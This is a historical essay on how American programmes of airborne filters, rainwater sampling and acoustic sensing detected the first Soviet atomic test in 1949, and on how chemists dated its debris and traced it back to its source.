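The specialists had considered three methods. Seismographs could record an explosion's ground waves, pressure sensors could record its sound, and filters could collect its radioactive debris. Oppenheimer thought all three would fail if the bomb exploded at high altitude. The explosion would not shake the ground, its noise might carry only a few hundred miles, and its debris, with no soil mixed in, would consist of particles too few and too small to detect. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that suitable instruments existed or could exist.

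In early March 1948, Air Force officers met scientists from the Commission and elsewhere, including the physicist Edward Teller. They agreed that only the seismic method had promise, and only for tests on the ground. Oppenheimer called the programme "nonsense" because he thought the chance of collecting fission fragments from a thousand miles away was remote.

Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, attended the meeting. His company had joined the programme by luck. In January, while repairing equipment at an Army laboratory in New Jersey, one of its engineers had heard that the Army was about to buy a large number of radiation instruments for a secret purpose. Henriques and the sales manager hurried there, guessed the purpose from the staff's remarks, and offered to supply people to run the instruments.

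After the March meeting, Henriques stayed up most of the night calculating what happens as a fireball cools. He concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles even without soil, and that some would be large enough for a filter to catch. Teller and Roderick Spence, a radiochemist at Los Alamos, looked at the figures the next day and thought them promising.

### Operation Fitzwilliam

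The Air Force tested the idea within weeks. In April and May 1948 the Americans exploded three bombs, called X-ray, Yoke and Zebra, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. These Sandstone tests were meant to try new bomb designs, but the Air Force added a detection trial, Operation Fitzwilliam, under the physicist Ellis Johnson. Tracerlab had about six weeks' notice to set up its field laboratories on Kwajalein, Guam and Hawaii.

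Johnson's teams tried almost everything that anyone had suggested:

- Aircraft flew 466 air-sampling missions, a total of 4,944 hours.
- Seismologists worked on islands close to the explosions, and the Naval Ordnance Laboratory placed seismographs at eight sites in the Pacific.
- The Army set up more than twenty acoustic sensors, and the Air Force sent others up on balloons from Kwajalein, Guam, Hawaii, New Mexico and Alabama.
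- Two teams pointed telescopes at the Moon to look for a reflected flash.
- Other groups looked for magnetic disturbances, a dent in the ionosphere above the explosion, and a change in the brightness of the sky over Los Alamos.

The seismic results were poor. Seismographs more than 800 kilometres away did not register Yoke, which at 49 kilotons was the largest nuclear explosion up to then. Johnson put the chance of telling a major explosion from an earthquake at about even. The acoustic sensors did somewhat better, detecting Yoke at 2,700 kilometres but the 18-kiloton Zebra at only 1,600, too short a range to cover the Soviet interior.

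Filters on an aircraft flying from the Azores, in the Atlantic, collected debris from the tests. Tracerlab's chemists identified fission products on filter papers from distant flights, and the Air Force called such evidence "irrefutable" in its report. Meteorologists also determined that the place to intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union was over the Pacific.

Tracerlab's chemists then found out why the filters had caught so much. The radioactivity was in a fairly small number of particles, each holding an enormous number of fission-product atoms. A used filter laid on photographic film produced small, separate spots. It should have darkened the film evenly if, as most scientists had assumed, fission products stayed as single atoms or molecules and attached themselves to ordinary dust. The chemists isolated 300 of the particles, mostly spheres, between 2 and 45 thousandths of a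 millimetre across.

This was what Henriques had predicted, although Sandstone did not fully resolve Oppenheimer's objection. The bombs exploded on towers, close enough to the ground to vaporise soil, so the case that a high explosion could be detected still rested partly on calculation. The trial did rule out detection by xenon, a gas that fission produces. Tracerlab analysed compressed air from 129 tanks and found insignificant amounts of it.

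### How the methods compared

| Method | What it senses | Farthest detection of a Sandstone test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismographs | Waves in the ground | Under 800 km | Earthquakes look similar |
| Acoustic sensors | Pressure waves in the air | 2,700 km for Yoke, 1,600 km for Zebra | Ambiguous signals |
| Filters on aircraft | Radioactive particles at altitude | About 14,000 km, from the Azores | Natural radioactivity; contaminated aircraft |
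| Counters and filters on the ground | Gamma rays and particles near the surface | About 12,000 km, in Washington | Strong natural radioactivity; depends on local winds |
| Rainwater | Fission products washed out of the air | About 14,000 km, in the Virgin Islands | Needs rain; old fallout on roofs |

The distances for debris are measured in a straight line from Eniwetok, so the debris itself must have travelled further. Ground waves and sound weaken as they spread, so a sensor's range depends on the size of the explosion. Debris also thins out, but the wind carries it to the observer, and a chemist can prove from a few particles that it came from fission, which an earthquake cannot produce.

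Aircraft had an advantage over ground filters because they could search for debris instead of waiting for it to arrive. The natural radioactivity that interferes with the measurements is also much weaker at altitude. Aircraft could filter more air, too. At a B-29's normal speed, about 850 cubic metres an hour passed through the filter paper, or 2,550 in three hours, while the Navy's ground blower forced only about 1,600 cubic metres through its paper in a whole day.

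Air sampling also kept costs down because the Air Force already flew weather aircraft over the northern Pacific and only had to fit them with filter boxes.

Radioactive debris does not show where the explosion took place, so analysts have to trace the winds backwards, and the error grows with every day. According to Burr, a Defense Department panel concluded in 1951 that radiochemical methods could not locate a test and that the acoustic method needed further development to do so.

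### The Navy's counters and Project Rainbarrel

The Naval Research Laboratory began its own programme in spring 1947, months before Eisenhower's directive. Its most sensitive ground-based instrument was a bundle of seven Geiger tubes that detected gamma rays from debris in the air. Particles produced by cosmic rays also set off Geiger tubes, but they tend to pass through several at once, whereas a gamma ray usually sets off only one, so the physicists wired the tubes to cancel out simultaneous signals.

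About 75 of these units were running from Panama to the Aleutian Islands before Sandstone. To keep the work secret, some physicists ran them at home. A Caltech professor put a unit weighing about 180 kilograms in his attic, and another stood behind the house of the *Physical Review*'s editor.

The instruments in and near Washington responded clearly to the Sandstone debris, but many of the others barely responded because of unfavourable winds. By September 1948 the Navy was using only the gamma-ray detectors at naval stations. Friedman and colleagues believe that if the whole network had kept running, most or all of the stations in the United States would have detected Joe-1. They may be right, since British aircraft in September 1949 collected debris about twenty times as radioactive as any they had obtained from Sandstone.

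The rainwater method originated early in 1948, when physicists noticed that the detector on the laboratory's roof gave higher readings whenever it rained. They put a shallow tray over the detector, and the count rose as the tray filled. The radioactivity was natural, but it showed that rain collects radioactive particles from a large volume of air and brings them down to one place.

Luther Lockhart, a chemist at the laboratory, learned from Washington's waterworks how to concentrate the particles. Engineers there treated the reservoir with aluminium sulphate, which formed flakes that carried silt to the bottom. In June 1948 Lockhart tried the method in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He reduced about 9,500 litres of old rainwater to 19 litres of sludge, and the chemists separated yttrium and cerium isotopes from it in the proportions expected from Sandstone.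 The laboratory classified his report Top Secret, and for a while Lockhart and his co-author lacked the clearance to read it.

A younger chemist, Jack Kane, then sampled ponds in the Aleutians and at Kodiak, Alaska. He found no fission products, and Friedman's team took this to mean that the Soviets had exploded nothing in the air for several years. Two ponds were too little evidence for that conclusion. They also held no detectable debris from the Sandstone tests only two months earlier, though those tests took place in the tropics and the winds that reach Alaska come from Asia.

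The laboratory's own roof had absorbed fallout from American tests and was slowly releasing it. Even after the chemists had the janitors scrub the roof, the next rain washed down large amounts of fission products. The Navy therefore bought new corrugated aluminium roofs, each about 93 square metres, and set them up at Washington and Kodiak with gutters running to storage tanks. Ten millimetres of rain on such a roof yields over 900 litres. Filters and gamma-ray detectors ran continuously beside the tanks, and the operators had orders to treat the water whenever the filters gave an unusual reading. If a radioactive cloud passed Kodiak in dry weather, they could wash the roof to collect the fallout.

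This system, Project Rainbarrel, was ready in April 1949. The Air Force objected that it depended on rain falling on one of the stations at the right time. Friedman and his co-authors reply that throughout the project it always rained when they needed it. But a system with two stations could be days late, while the aircraft did not have to wait.

### The network of 1949

The Air Force called its own system the Interim Surveillance Research Net. The 375th Weather Reconnaissance Squadron flew two missions a day from Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks, Alaska. One went to the North Pole and back, and the other flew along the Pacific side of the Soviet Union to Japan and returned the next day. Other routes reached as far south as Guam, and the full schedule required up to seven long flights every 48 hours. About 1,300 people supported the network directly or indirectly. Some crews in the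 United States stood ready to make extra flights after an alert.

The WB-29s flew at about 18,000 feet. Every three hours the crew depressurised the aircraft and changed the filters, in temperatures as low as −50°C. They called the filter device the "bug-catcher", and nobody had told them what it was for. Gordin describes the filter as a slab of charcoal between wire screens, but Northrup and Rock say it was paper. The Sandstone flights had also used paper, a Chemical Warfare type made of asbestos and cellulose fibres on a cotton backing.

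After the aircraft landed, technicians measured each paper with a Geiger counter and reported high readings to AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington. Papers that needed more study went to a new Tracerlab laboratory in Berkeley, California, where chemists could identify fission products and estimate when they had formed.

The other services ran the rest of the network. The Coast and Geodetic Survey monitored its seismographs and discreetly obtained readings from foreign stations, the Army's Signal Corps ran acoustic sensors, and the Navy monitored underwater sound and rainwater. In practice the network depended on the filters, because the trial had shown that the seismic and acoustic instruments could not detect a test from far enough away.

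### Thresholds and false alarms

After Sandstone, AFOAT-1 set the alert level at 100 counts a minute for papers from aircraft and 300 for papers on the ground. On 1 August 1949, it lowered the aircraft level to 50 based on experience.

Any alarm threshold is a compromise. A high one reduces false alarms from natural radioactivity, but it misses clouds that have thinned out or that the aircraft only grazed. Better counters would not have removed the problem, because the technicians could not control how much natural radioactivity the air contained on a given day. Random counting error was already small. A filter paper that gives 50 counts a minute produces about 500 in ten minutes, and chance changes that total by only about 22, or 4 per cent, leaving aside the counter's own background.

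Most of that radioactivity comes from radon and thoron, gases that seep out of the ground. Their decay products stick to dust, which filters collect. These products are more concentrated near the surface, which is a good reason for the higher threshold on the ground. They also fade much faster than a mixture of fission products. In the Sandstone measurements, one group of decay products had a half-life of 30 to 50 minutes and another of 10 to 15 hours.

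Technicians could therefore measure a suspicious filter paper again and see how fast its radioactivity fell. The Air Force's report advised caution with this test for up to three days after collection, by which time only about 1 to 4 per cent of the longer-lived natural activity remains. Waiting gave a clearer answer, but the cloud would have moved on. AFOAT-1 could instead send up more aircraft before it was sure.

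The radioactivity on each filter paper was unevenly spread because it came from a limited number of specks. When Tracerlab's chemists cut papers in half, the radioactivity of the two halves sometimes differed by as much as 40 per cent. A paper from the edge of a cloud might catch several specks or hardly any, so one low reading did not prove that the air was clean.

The system produced 111 alerts before the Soviet test, or about two a week if they began with interim surveillance in August 1948. AFOAT-1 treated each one as a possible Soviet test, and traced them to volcanic eruptions, earthquakes or ordinary changes in background radioactivity. Gordin describes the alerts as readings above 50 counts a minute, but the threshold was 100 for nearly all of that period.

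The most troublesome false readings came from real fission products. About four weeks after Sandstone, filter papers from routine flights out of Guam were found to be radioactive, and chemical analysis confirmed that the cause was fission. The debris came from the American tests, because some of the aircraft had flown close to the explosions and their filter boxes were still contaminated. Chemical analysis could not have revealed this kind of error unless it also dated the debris, so the investigators recommended cleaning the aircraft and replacing the boxes.

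AFOAT-1 had another false alarm in mid-August 1949, two weeks after it lowered the alert threshold. It alerted the Navy, whose stations found no bomb debris. On 3 September, the first filter paper from the Soviet cloud measured 85 counts a minute, which would not have caused an alert in July. But the lower threshold probably made little difference, because the next paper from the same flight measured 153.

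### The dispute over money

AFOAT-1 built the network while arguing with the Research and Development Board, which coordinated military research and controlled the services' research budgets. Eisenhower's directive had included no funding. Operation Fitzwilliam went ahead only because Strauss arranged for the Atomic Energy Commission to lend money left over from the Manhattan Project, and other agencies advanced more.

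In August 1948 AFOAT-1 asked for $30 million for research and development in the fiscal year that had just begun, and $13.4 million for the next. The Board's Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Oppenheimer, approved only the work on debris and some studies of how to tell explosions from earthquakes. It said acoustic detection did not deserve further effort because it had shown so little promise at long range and was so ambiguous compared with radiochemistry. The Air Force asked for a review by the Board's geophysics committee, but the Board supported Oppenheimer's committee. The $30 million request was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million.

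By this time Oppenheimer had accepted the Sandstone results. He had dismissed the collection of debris in March, but in August his committee ranked it first. The committee was right that filters were the best way to learn that a test had happened, but it gave too little weight to locating the test, which filters could not do well. The committee also left the United States relying heavily on a single method. Critics had already pointed out that the Soviets might defeat this method by exploding a bomb high enough to reduce the fallout.

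The Navy's scientists thought the Air Force's plans extravagant for a different reason. They had asked for only $80,000 to set up a Rainbarrel network, while by their account AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million to fly filters on B-29s. The comparison is unfair because the Air Force's request, which was for about that much, also covered research on the other methods. Gordin puts Rainbarrel's cost at $150,000, which he says was just over a tenth of the cost of the airborne programme. The airborne programme would then have cost less than $1.5 million, so he must be counting much less than AFOAT-1's full request.

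The Board approved the plan for routine flights in October 1948, but the argument over research continued after James Conant, the president of Harvard, succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. In March 1949 Vandenberg, now the Air Force's Chief of Staff, took the matter to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Board considered the memorandum they sent too vague to act on and appointed a panel of consultants to study the question for several months. Meanwhile, the Committee on Atomic Energy repeated that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

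The panel reported in September, while Tracerlab was analysing the Soviet debris. It recommended cutting back the programme's research and setting the year's budget $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed, although the fiscal year was less than three months old. By 16 September the recommendation had reached the Board, which had ordered an end to further spending. Officials who knew about the debris then persuaded the Board's chairman, Karl Compton, to reverse the order. After the test, Burr writes, the Air Force obtained the money it wanted for a full network of acoustic, seismic and radiological stations.

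## Alert 112: catching and tracing the radioactive cloud

Five days after the Soviet test, a WB-29 on the routine run from Misawa in northern Japan to Eielson in Alaska flew into the edge of the debris cloud. East of the Kamchatka Peninsula, its crew exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. Technicians at Eielson measured 85 counts a minute on the paper, then 153 on a companion paper from the same flight. Their report reached AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington shortly after dinner on Saturday, 3 September 1949, according to Northrup and Rock, and became the network's 112th alert.

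The evidence for dating the flight to 3 September is much better than the evidence for 1 September, the date some accounts give. The CIA memorandum of 9 September, which Atomic Archive reproduces, describes the first sample as "secured 3 September", and Burr gives the same date for the flight. Northrup and Rock describe the staff following the readings through the Sunday and Monday of Labor Day weekend, 4 and 5 September. If the aircraft had landed on 1 September, Eielson would have had to hold back a reading well above the alert level for two days.

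### What the decay curve showed

The two readings alone proved little, since natural causes had explained all 111 earlier alerts. A meteorologist who worked for AFOAT-1 told the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that even an unused filter paper is slightly radioactive. AFOAT-1 sent the more radioactive paper to Tracerlab in California, but it would take three days to arrive. Meanwhile, the technicians at Eielson kept measuring the first paper's radioactivity, and the staff in Washington plotted each result.

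A single radioactive isotope loses the same fraction of its activity in every equal interval. Fission products are a mixture of many isotopes, and the short-lived ones disappear first, so the mixture decays more slowly as it ages. Physicists often use this approximation:

A(t) = A₁ × t^(−1.2)

Here t is the time since the explosion in days, A(t) is the activity at that time, and A₁ is the activity one day after the explosion. The table applies the formula to fission products that were five days old when first counted. It compares them with the decay products of radon and thoron, the natural gases that caused most false alarms, using half-lives of 40 minutes and 10.6 hours respectively. Each column gives the counts per minute on an 85-count paper if all its activity came from one source.

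| Hours after the first count | Radon products | Thoron products | Five-day-old fission products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 | 83 |
| 12 | 0 | 39 | 76 |
| 24 | 0 | 18 | 68 |
| 48 | 0 | 4 | 57 |

A real filter paper would hold some of each, so its activity would drop quickly at first and then level off. By Monday evening, almost all the remaining activity would have come from fission.

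The slope also gave a rough idea of the debris's age. Fission products five days old lose about a fifth of their activity in the next day, but after a month they lose only about 4 per cent a day. Contamination left over from the Sandstone tests, by then well over a year old, would have lost hardly any activity over the weekend.

As the points accumulated, the staff grew surer that there were fresh fission products in the air, but they still found it hard to believe that these came from a bomb. A chart left in the centre after Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test.

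### Following the cloud

AFOAT-1 had to decide where to send more aircraft while the cloud was still moving. The first filter paper could have caught the tail of the cloud, with most of the debris already somewhere to the east, or the front, with most of it yet to arrive. The staff therefore scheduled one flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday, to search different parts of the Pacific. They later sent an aircraft over the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska.

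On Monday evening, word came from Japan of debris at 10,000 feet. By 6 September there had been further interceptions over northern Japan and the Aleutians. Invention & Technology reports that one sample taken two days after the first was 20 times the alert level, which would be 1,000 counts a minute. Much stronger debris was therefore still arriving from the west, and the first filter paper had caught the leading edge of the cloud. The flights to Hawaii and from California also found debris, so the cloud had stretched across thousands of kilometres of ocean.

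The Air Force made 92 special flights between 3 and 16 September, or six to seven a day, nearly twice the rate of the full routine schedule. The flights ranged from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The crews brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. According to the AFOAT-1 meteorologist, crews on later flights changed their filters at least every hour, instead of every three hours, to find the centre of the cloud. They also flew at different altitudes to measure its width and height.

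On 9 September, according to *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019), American intelligence knew that something strange had happened but not what it was. That day's CIA memorandum included a volcano among its possible explanations because volcanic activity had been reported in the islands of northern Japan on 2 September. An eruption can throw natural radioactivity into the air, but it does not produce fission products. Gases from Hanford would have contained some, but to reach the aircraft they would have had to drift west on low winds, rise, and come back east on the prevailing westerlies. An explosion in Asia explained the samples more simply than either.

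### Rainwater and the British flights

The Navy's ground stations picked up the cloud as it moved east. At Kodiak, the gamma-ray detector gave a strong signal during rain between 6 and 12 September, and again between 13 and 17 September, according to Friedman and colleagues. The evidence in the Navy's report of 22 September begins only on 9 September, so the Kodiak station may not have had a clear result before then. In Washington, the laboratory's air monitor responded on 10 September, and the chemists sampled the next rain on 13 September.

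The operators at Kodiak treated the rainwater to concentrate the debris, and special flights carried the sludge to Washington. The best samples gave tens of thousands of counts a minute. The Air Force had also asked the Navy's chemists to analyse a filter paper from a Japan–Alaska flight, but it gave only a few counts a minute, and the chemists decided not to interrupt their work on the rain samples for it. The rain had given them far more material, though it reached them several days after the first aircraft sample.

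By then meteorologists expected the debris to leave North America and pass north of Scotland. Truman gave permission to tell the British, who ordered special sampling flights and also collected debris. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and could have missed important evidence. The British samples gave the Americans a check from another country's aircraft and laboratories, although the Americans had told the British where to look.

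### Tracing the air back to its source

The samples showed where the debris had gone but not its origin. AFOAT-1 gave that problem to the US Weather Bureau, where Lester Machta led a research group of about a dozen people.

To trace air backwards, a meteorologist starts from the place and time of a sample and reads the wind there from a chart for that altitude. The wind's speed and direction show roughly where the air was some hours earlier. The meteorologist then repeats the step from that position, using the chart for the earlier time. Over the Soviet Union, this method depended on Soviet weather reports, which the Americans picked up by radio. The AFOAT-1 meteorologist recalled that the reports were few, but enough that the Weather Bureau was "not flying blind".

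Small errors in the wind estimates add up at each step of tracing a cloud backward. The filter added to the uncertainty because the WB-29 had flown roughly the length of Kamchatka in three hours, and nobody could tell where along the way the paper had caught its particles. The Weather Bureau therefore traced paths back from both ends of that stretch and from a couple of points in between. The paths from the northern end led to northern Siberia, and those from the southern end led to somewhere south of Siberia.

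The paths spread further because a bomb's cloud fills a deep layer of the atmosphere, where winds at different heights blow at different speeds and often in different directions. Debris collected at 10,000 feet could have travelled by a different route from debris collected at 18,000 feet, and particles also sink or rise on the way. The analysts could therefore only mark areas where the explosion was more or less likely to have taken place, rather than trace the debris to a single point.

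The largest error in locating the test came from its estimated date. The cloud's path alone could not show where the explosion had happened, so analysts had to trace it back to the day of the test, which they estimated from the age of the debris. The first laboratory result suggested 27 August, and the Weather Bureau's path back to that day ended in European Russia. The AFOAT-1 meteorologist recalled learning much later that the date calculation had given too much weight to one isotope. With the corrected date of 29 August, the path ended near Semipalatinsk.

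A rough calculation supports this. Semipalatinsk is about 5,400 kilometres in a straight line from the waters east of Kamchatka, and the debris covered that distance in a little over five days, or about 1,000 kilometres a day. If the debris had travelled at the same speed for two more days, the explosion would have been about 2,000 kilometres further west, around the Volga instead of in Kazakhstan.

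An American map of the period also fits his account. *Friday Images* (2012) reproduces it from Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* and notes that officials thought 27 August more likely than the true date, 29 August. The Weather Bureau's full report, dated 29 September, gave a range of 27 to 29 August.

The meteorologist remembered the corrected path as ending only "a hundred miles or so" from the true site. That accuracy was at best lucky, and he may have been thinking of the acoustic finding, for which Burr gives the same figure. In September 1949 the analysts could say only that the source lay somewhere over Asia between about the 35th and 170th meridians east. That band runs from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka, about 9,700 kilometres along the latitude of Semipalatinsk. The wind evidence therefore supported a Soviet test over an accident at Hanford, but the test could have taken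 place almost anywhere in the Soviet Union.

### The acoustic signals found later

A sound wave or an earth tremor could have narrowed this down, and AFOAT-1 asked the other services to check their records. The Army's Signal Corps found no sound wave from the Soviet Union, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey found no ground wave. Northrup and Rock write that without either wave, AFOAT-1 could not closely determine the test's place, time or yield. Invention & Technology says the quantity of debris and the weather pattern gave a decent estimate of the yield, but Northrup had been AFOAT-1's technical director and was in a better position to know.

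The lack of a signal should not have surprised anyone after Sandstone. The Soviet bomb was about as powerful as Sandstone's Zebra test. The acoustic sensors had detected Zebra at no more than 1,600 kilometres, and the seismographs had done worse. American bases in Germany and northern Japan were nearly 5,000 kilometres from Semipalatinsk.

Analysts later re-examined the acoustic records closely and found weak signals at two stations. They had a much better chance this time because they now had an approximate date from the debris. Natural sources constantly send pressure waves through the atmosphere, so people don't notice a faint one unless they have reason to expect it. Sound takes about four and a half hours to travel 5,000 kilometres, so the analysts could calculate when a signal from any proposed time and place should have arrived.

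Two stations can be enough to locate an explosion. Each has several sensors some distance apart, and the delays between the wave's arrivals at these sensors give the direction it came from. The explosion was where the two directions cross. Once analysts know the distance, they can subtract the travel time to find when the bomb went off, and they can estimate its yield from the strength and shape of the wave.

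The signals placed the test at Semipalatinsk at 1 a.m. Greenwich time (7 a.m. at the site) and indicated a yield of about 20 kilotons; the usual figure today is 22. Burr reports that American intelligence could apparently fix the place to within 100 miles (160 kilometres) and the time to within 10 minutes. The two margins are consistent, since sound travels about 180 kilometres in 10 minutes. The signals located the test far better than the wind analysis did, but the acoustic network had not detected the test by itself, and nobody would have looked at its records again without the debris.

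### How much was luck

An aircraft was fairly likely to meet the cloud, because aircraft flew between Japan and Alaska every day, across the usual path of air from the Soviet Union, and the cloud took several days to pass. If bad weather had grounded the flight on 3 September, another crew would probably have found stronger debris within two days.

Even if every aircraft had missed the cloud, the Navy's instruments at Kodiak and Washington, which ran continuously, would have recorded the debris by about 10 September. Outside the network, a Hanford employee named Jack Healy noticed strange readings in early September on air filters that the plant had put on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain to study how contamination varied with height. According to IFLScience's *The Green Run*, a popular account, the readings fell so quickly that they suggested a recent nuclear test. Healy might not have known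 whom to tell, but his filters show that it would have been hard for the whole country to miss the debris.

A delay would still have made the explosion harder to date, because the shortest-lived fission products, which are among the most useful for dating, fade within days. The less frequent British flights could easily have missed them, since the next was due sixteen days after the test, when the main cloud might already have passed.

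The Americans were lucky in when and how the Soviets tested. The Soviet government had once planned to have its bomb ready by 1 March 1949, about a month before the American network began operating routinely. The bomb also exploded close to the ground, as the Sandstone bombs had, so the Americans did not have to collect debris from an explosion high in the air, which Oppenheimer had doubted was possible.

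## What laboratory analysis of the debris showed

The first filter paper took about three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, and others that were far more radioactive soon followed. Lloyd Zumwalt, who ran the laboratory, recalled that his group worked around the clock for two weeks and that he slept no more than four hours a day, according to Invention & Technology. The chemists had to find out whether the radioactivity came from fission, when the fission had happened, and whether a bomb or a reactor had caused it. If it was a bomb, they also wanted to know what it was made of.

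### Proving that it was fission

The decay that AFOAT-1 plotted over the Labor Day weekend had already pointed to fission. Chemical analysis could prove it, because fission and natural decay produce different elements. Radon and thoron decay into the heavy elements polonium, lead and bismuth. Fission splits an atom roughly in two, producing lighter elements such as zirconium, molybdenum, barium and cerium. Barium in nature is not radioactive, so radioactive barium in the air has to come from a bomb or a reactor.

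The quantities were minute. A sample that gives 1,000 counts a minute from barium-140 can hold as few as 26 million atoms of it, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. To handle so little material, radiochemists dissolve the filter paper and add a weighed amount of ordinary barium. The two kinds of barium behave alike in chemical reactions, so when the chemists turn the barium into a solid, it contains both. They weigh the solid to find how much barium they lost, and correct the count for that loss. They do the same for the other elements.

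Invention & Technology lists barium, cerium, lead, molybdenum and zirconium among the fission products that Tracerlab separated. Lead is not a fission product, because its atoms are much too heavy to be fragments of uranium or plutonium. If the chemists did separate lead, they probably wanted to measure the natural radioactivity on the filter paper, since one of thoron's decay products is a radioactive lead isotope.

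Tracerlab had practised on the Sandstone debris the year before, but so hurriedly that the U.S. Air Force called the analyses only semi-quantitative. They were accurate enough to prove fission, but dating an explosion required much more accurate measurements. The false alarms of the following months gave the chemists a chance to improve their technique.

### Dating the explosion

The simplest way to date debris is from the decay of its total activity. If activity falls as t^(−1.2), debris that is two weeks old loses about 8.6 per cent a day. But when the U.S. Air Force followed the decay of Sandstone filter papers for 25,000 hours, nearly three years, it found an exponent of 1.0. With that exponent, a loss of 8.6 per cent a day means the debris is less than 12 days old. The difference between the two ages, more than two days, was too large an uncertainty for the meteorologists, who needed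 the date to trace the winds.

Tracerlab's chemists worked with individual isotopes instead. The activity of a single isotope falls as exp(−λt), where t is the time since the explosion and λ, the decay constant, is 0.693 divided by the half-life. Nobody knew what fraction of the bomb's debris a filter paper had caught, so the activity of one isotope could not give a date. The ratio of two isotopes on the same paper can, because the unknown fraction cancels out:

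R = R₀ × exp(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

R₀ is the ratio of the two activities just after the explosion, and R is the ratio when the chemists measure it. Solving for the time gives:

t = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)

The ratio of barium-140 to zirconium-95 activity can date an explosion. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days and zirconium-95 has one of 64 days, so their decay constants are 0.0544 and 0.0108 per day, a difference of 0.0435. If an explosion made equal numbers of both atoms, the barium would at first be about five times as active (R₀ = 5.02) because it decays five times as fast. If chemists then measured a ratio of 2.73 on 12 September, the time since the explosion would be t = ln(5.02 ÷ 2.73) ÷ 0.0435 = 14 days, which gives a date of 29 August. A measurement 5 per cent too high, at 2.87, would give 12.9 days and shift the date by about 1.1 days.

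An isotope with a shorter half-life gives a more precise date, because the ratio changes faster. The table shows how the same 5 per cent error affects the date when chemists measure other isotopes against zirconium-95.

| Isotope | Half-life (days) | Shift in the date from a 5% error | Share left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium-141 | 32.5 | 4.6 days | 74% |
| Barium-140 | 12.75 | 1.1 days | 47% |
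| Silver-111 | 7.5 | 14 hours | 27% |
| Molybdenum-99 | 2.75 | 5 hours | 3% |

A laboratory can use molybdenum-99 to date an explosion to within hours, but only if it gets samples quickly. After five weeks, about one atom in 7,000 would be left.

The formula also requires the right value of R₀, which depends on how often fission produces each isotope. The wartime Plutonium Project had issued a table of half-lives and fission yields, *Nuclei Formed in Fission*, but the yields differ between uranium and plutonium. By modern figures, using the uranium-235 yields of barium and zirconium to date plutonium debris would give an error of about three and a half days. Tracerlab therefore calibrated its methods on material that Los Alamos had irradiated, as Northrup and Rock describe. Any error in the published yields, or in a counter's efficiency for a particular isotope, would then affect the known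 and unknown samples alike.

Calibration could not correct for the way the debris formed. Some barium-140 begins as xenon, a gas, so particles that condense early in the fireball can contain too little barium. This makes the debris look older than it is, and a shortage of 8 per cent moves the estimated date back by two days. A similar effect may explain Tracerlab's mistaken first date of 27 August, though the AFOAT-1 meteorologist did not name the isotope he blamed for the error.

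### Telling a bomb from a reactor

Fission products could also have come from an accident at a reactor or a plutonium plant. The best way to tell a bomb from an accident was to date several isotopes separately. All the fission in a bomb happens within about a millionth of a second, so every isotope has the same "radioactive birthday", as Invention & Technology puts it. In a reactor, fission goes on for months, so long-lived isotopes build up throughout, while short-lived ones soon decay as fast as the reactor makes them.

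If a reactor blew up after running steadily for 100 days, a chemist who tested the debris that day, using the bomb formula and zirconium-95 as the second isotope, would get an age of 37 days from cerium-141, 28 from barium-140, 21 from silver-111 and 11 from molybdenum-99. No single bomb explosion could produce that pattern. If the four isotopes gave the same date, the debris could not have come from a reactor that had been running for months.

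Unlike the debris, waste from a plutonium plant would have had very little molybdenum-99 left, because workers normally let irradiated uranium stand for weeks before dissolving it. Gases from Hanford's stacks could not explain the zirconium or cerium, which do not form gases under those conditions.

An accidental chain reaction in a lump of plutonium was harder to exclude, because its fission products would also have formed all at once. But such a reaction soon stops because the metal heats up and expands. It splits less than a millionth as many atoms as a 20-kiloton bomb, which splits about 3 × 10²⁴, and so would not have contaminated the air over thousands of kilometres of ocean.

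John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, later said that by 14 September, 95 per cent of the experts analysing the data were convinced that the source was a bomb.

### Uranium and plutonium in the device

The debris also contained neptunium-239, a short-lived isotope that forms as uranium-238 turns into plutonium. About a quarter of what remained decayed each day. Tracerlab had not yet calibrated its measurements for neptunium. Northrup and Rock describe a hurried call to Los Alamos, which irradiated the necessary material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on Monday. By then, only about 1.5 per cent of the bomb's neptunium was left.

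The chemists concluded from the calibration that the Soviet device contained normal uranium, meaning uranium with its natural mix of isotopes. Neptunium could not show that the device was a bomb, because every uranium-fuelled reactor makes it too. But the chemists had decided on other grounds that it was a bomb. Since normal uranium cannot explode by itself, the obvious place for it was the tamper, a heavy shell around the core that reflects neutrons and holds the core together a moment longer.

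AFOAT-1 concluded by 19 September that the core was plutonium. Invention & Technology says that Tracerlab reasoned from the presence of both plutonium and uranium-238, but Northrup and Rock do not list plutonium among the laboratories' findings by that stage. They do list silver-111 and ruthenium, which may have been better evidence. Plutonium is heavier than uranium, and when it splits, the extra mass goes mostly to the lighter fragment, so it produces more of these two elements. By modern measurements, about 0.4 per cent of slow-neutron fissions in uranium-235 lead to ruthenium-106, compared with more than 4 per cent in plutonium-239. Silver-111 is about 17 times as common in plutonium-239 fission as in uranium-235 fission.

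The Navy's rainwater samples provided direct proof. The Naval Research Laboratory had found no fission products in its Kodiak samples from April to August 1949, so any fallout found there in September was unlikely to be left over from American tests. The September samples were so radioactive that the laboratory's chemists thought they might be able to extract plutonium. Friedman and colleagues recount that Richard Baus and Luther Lockhart separated a fraction that gave about 10 counts a minute of alpha particles, which plutonium emits as it decays. If the counter caught every particle, the sample held about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ grams of plutonium-239.

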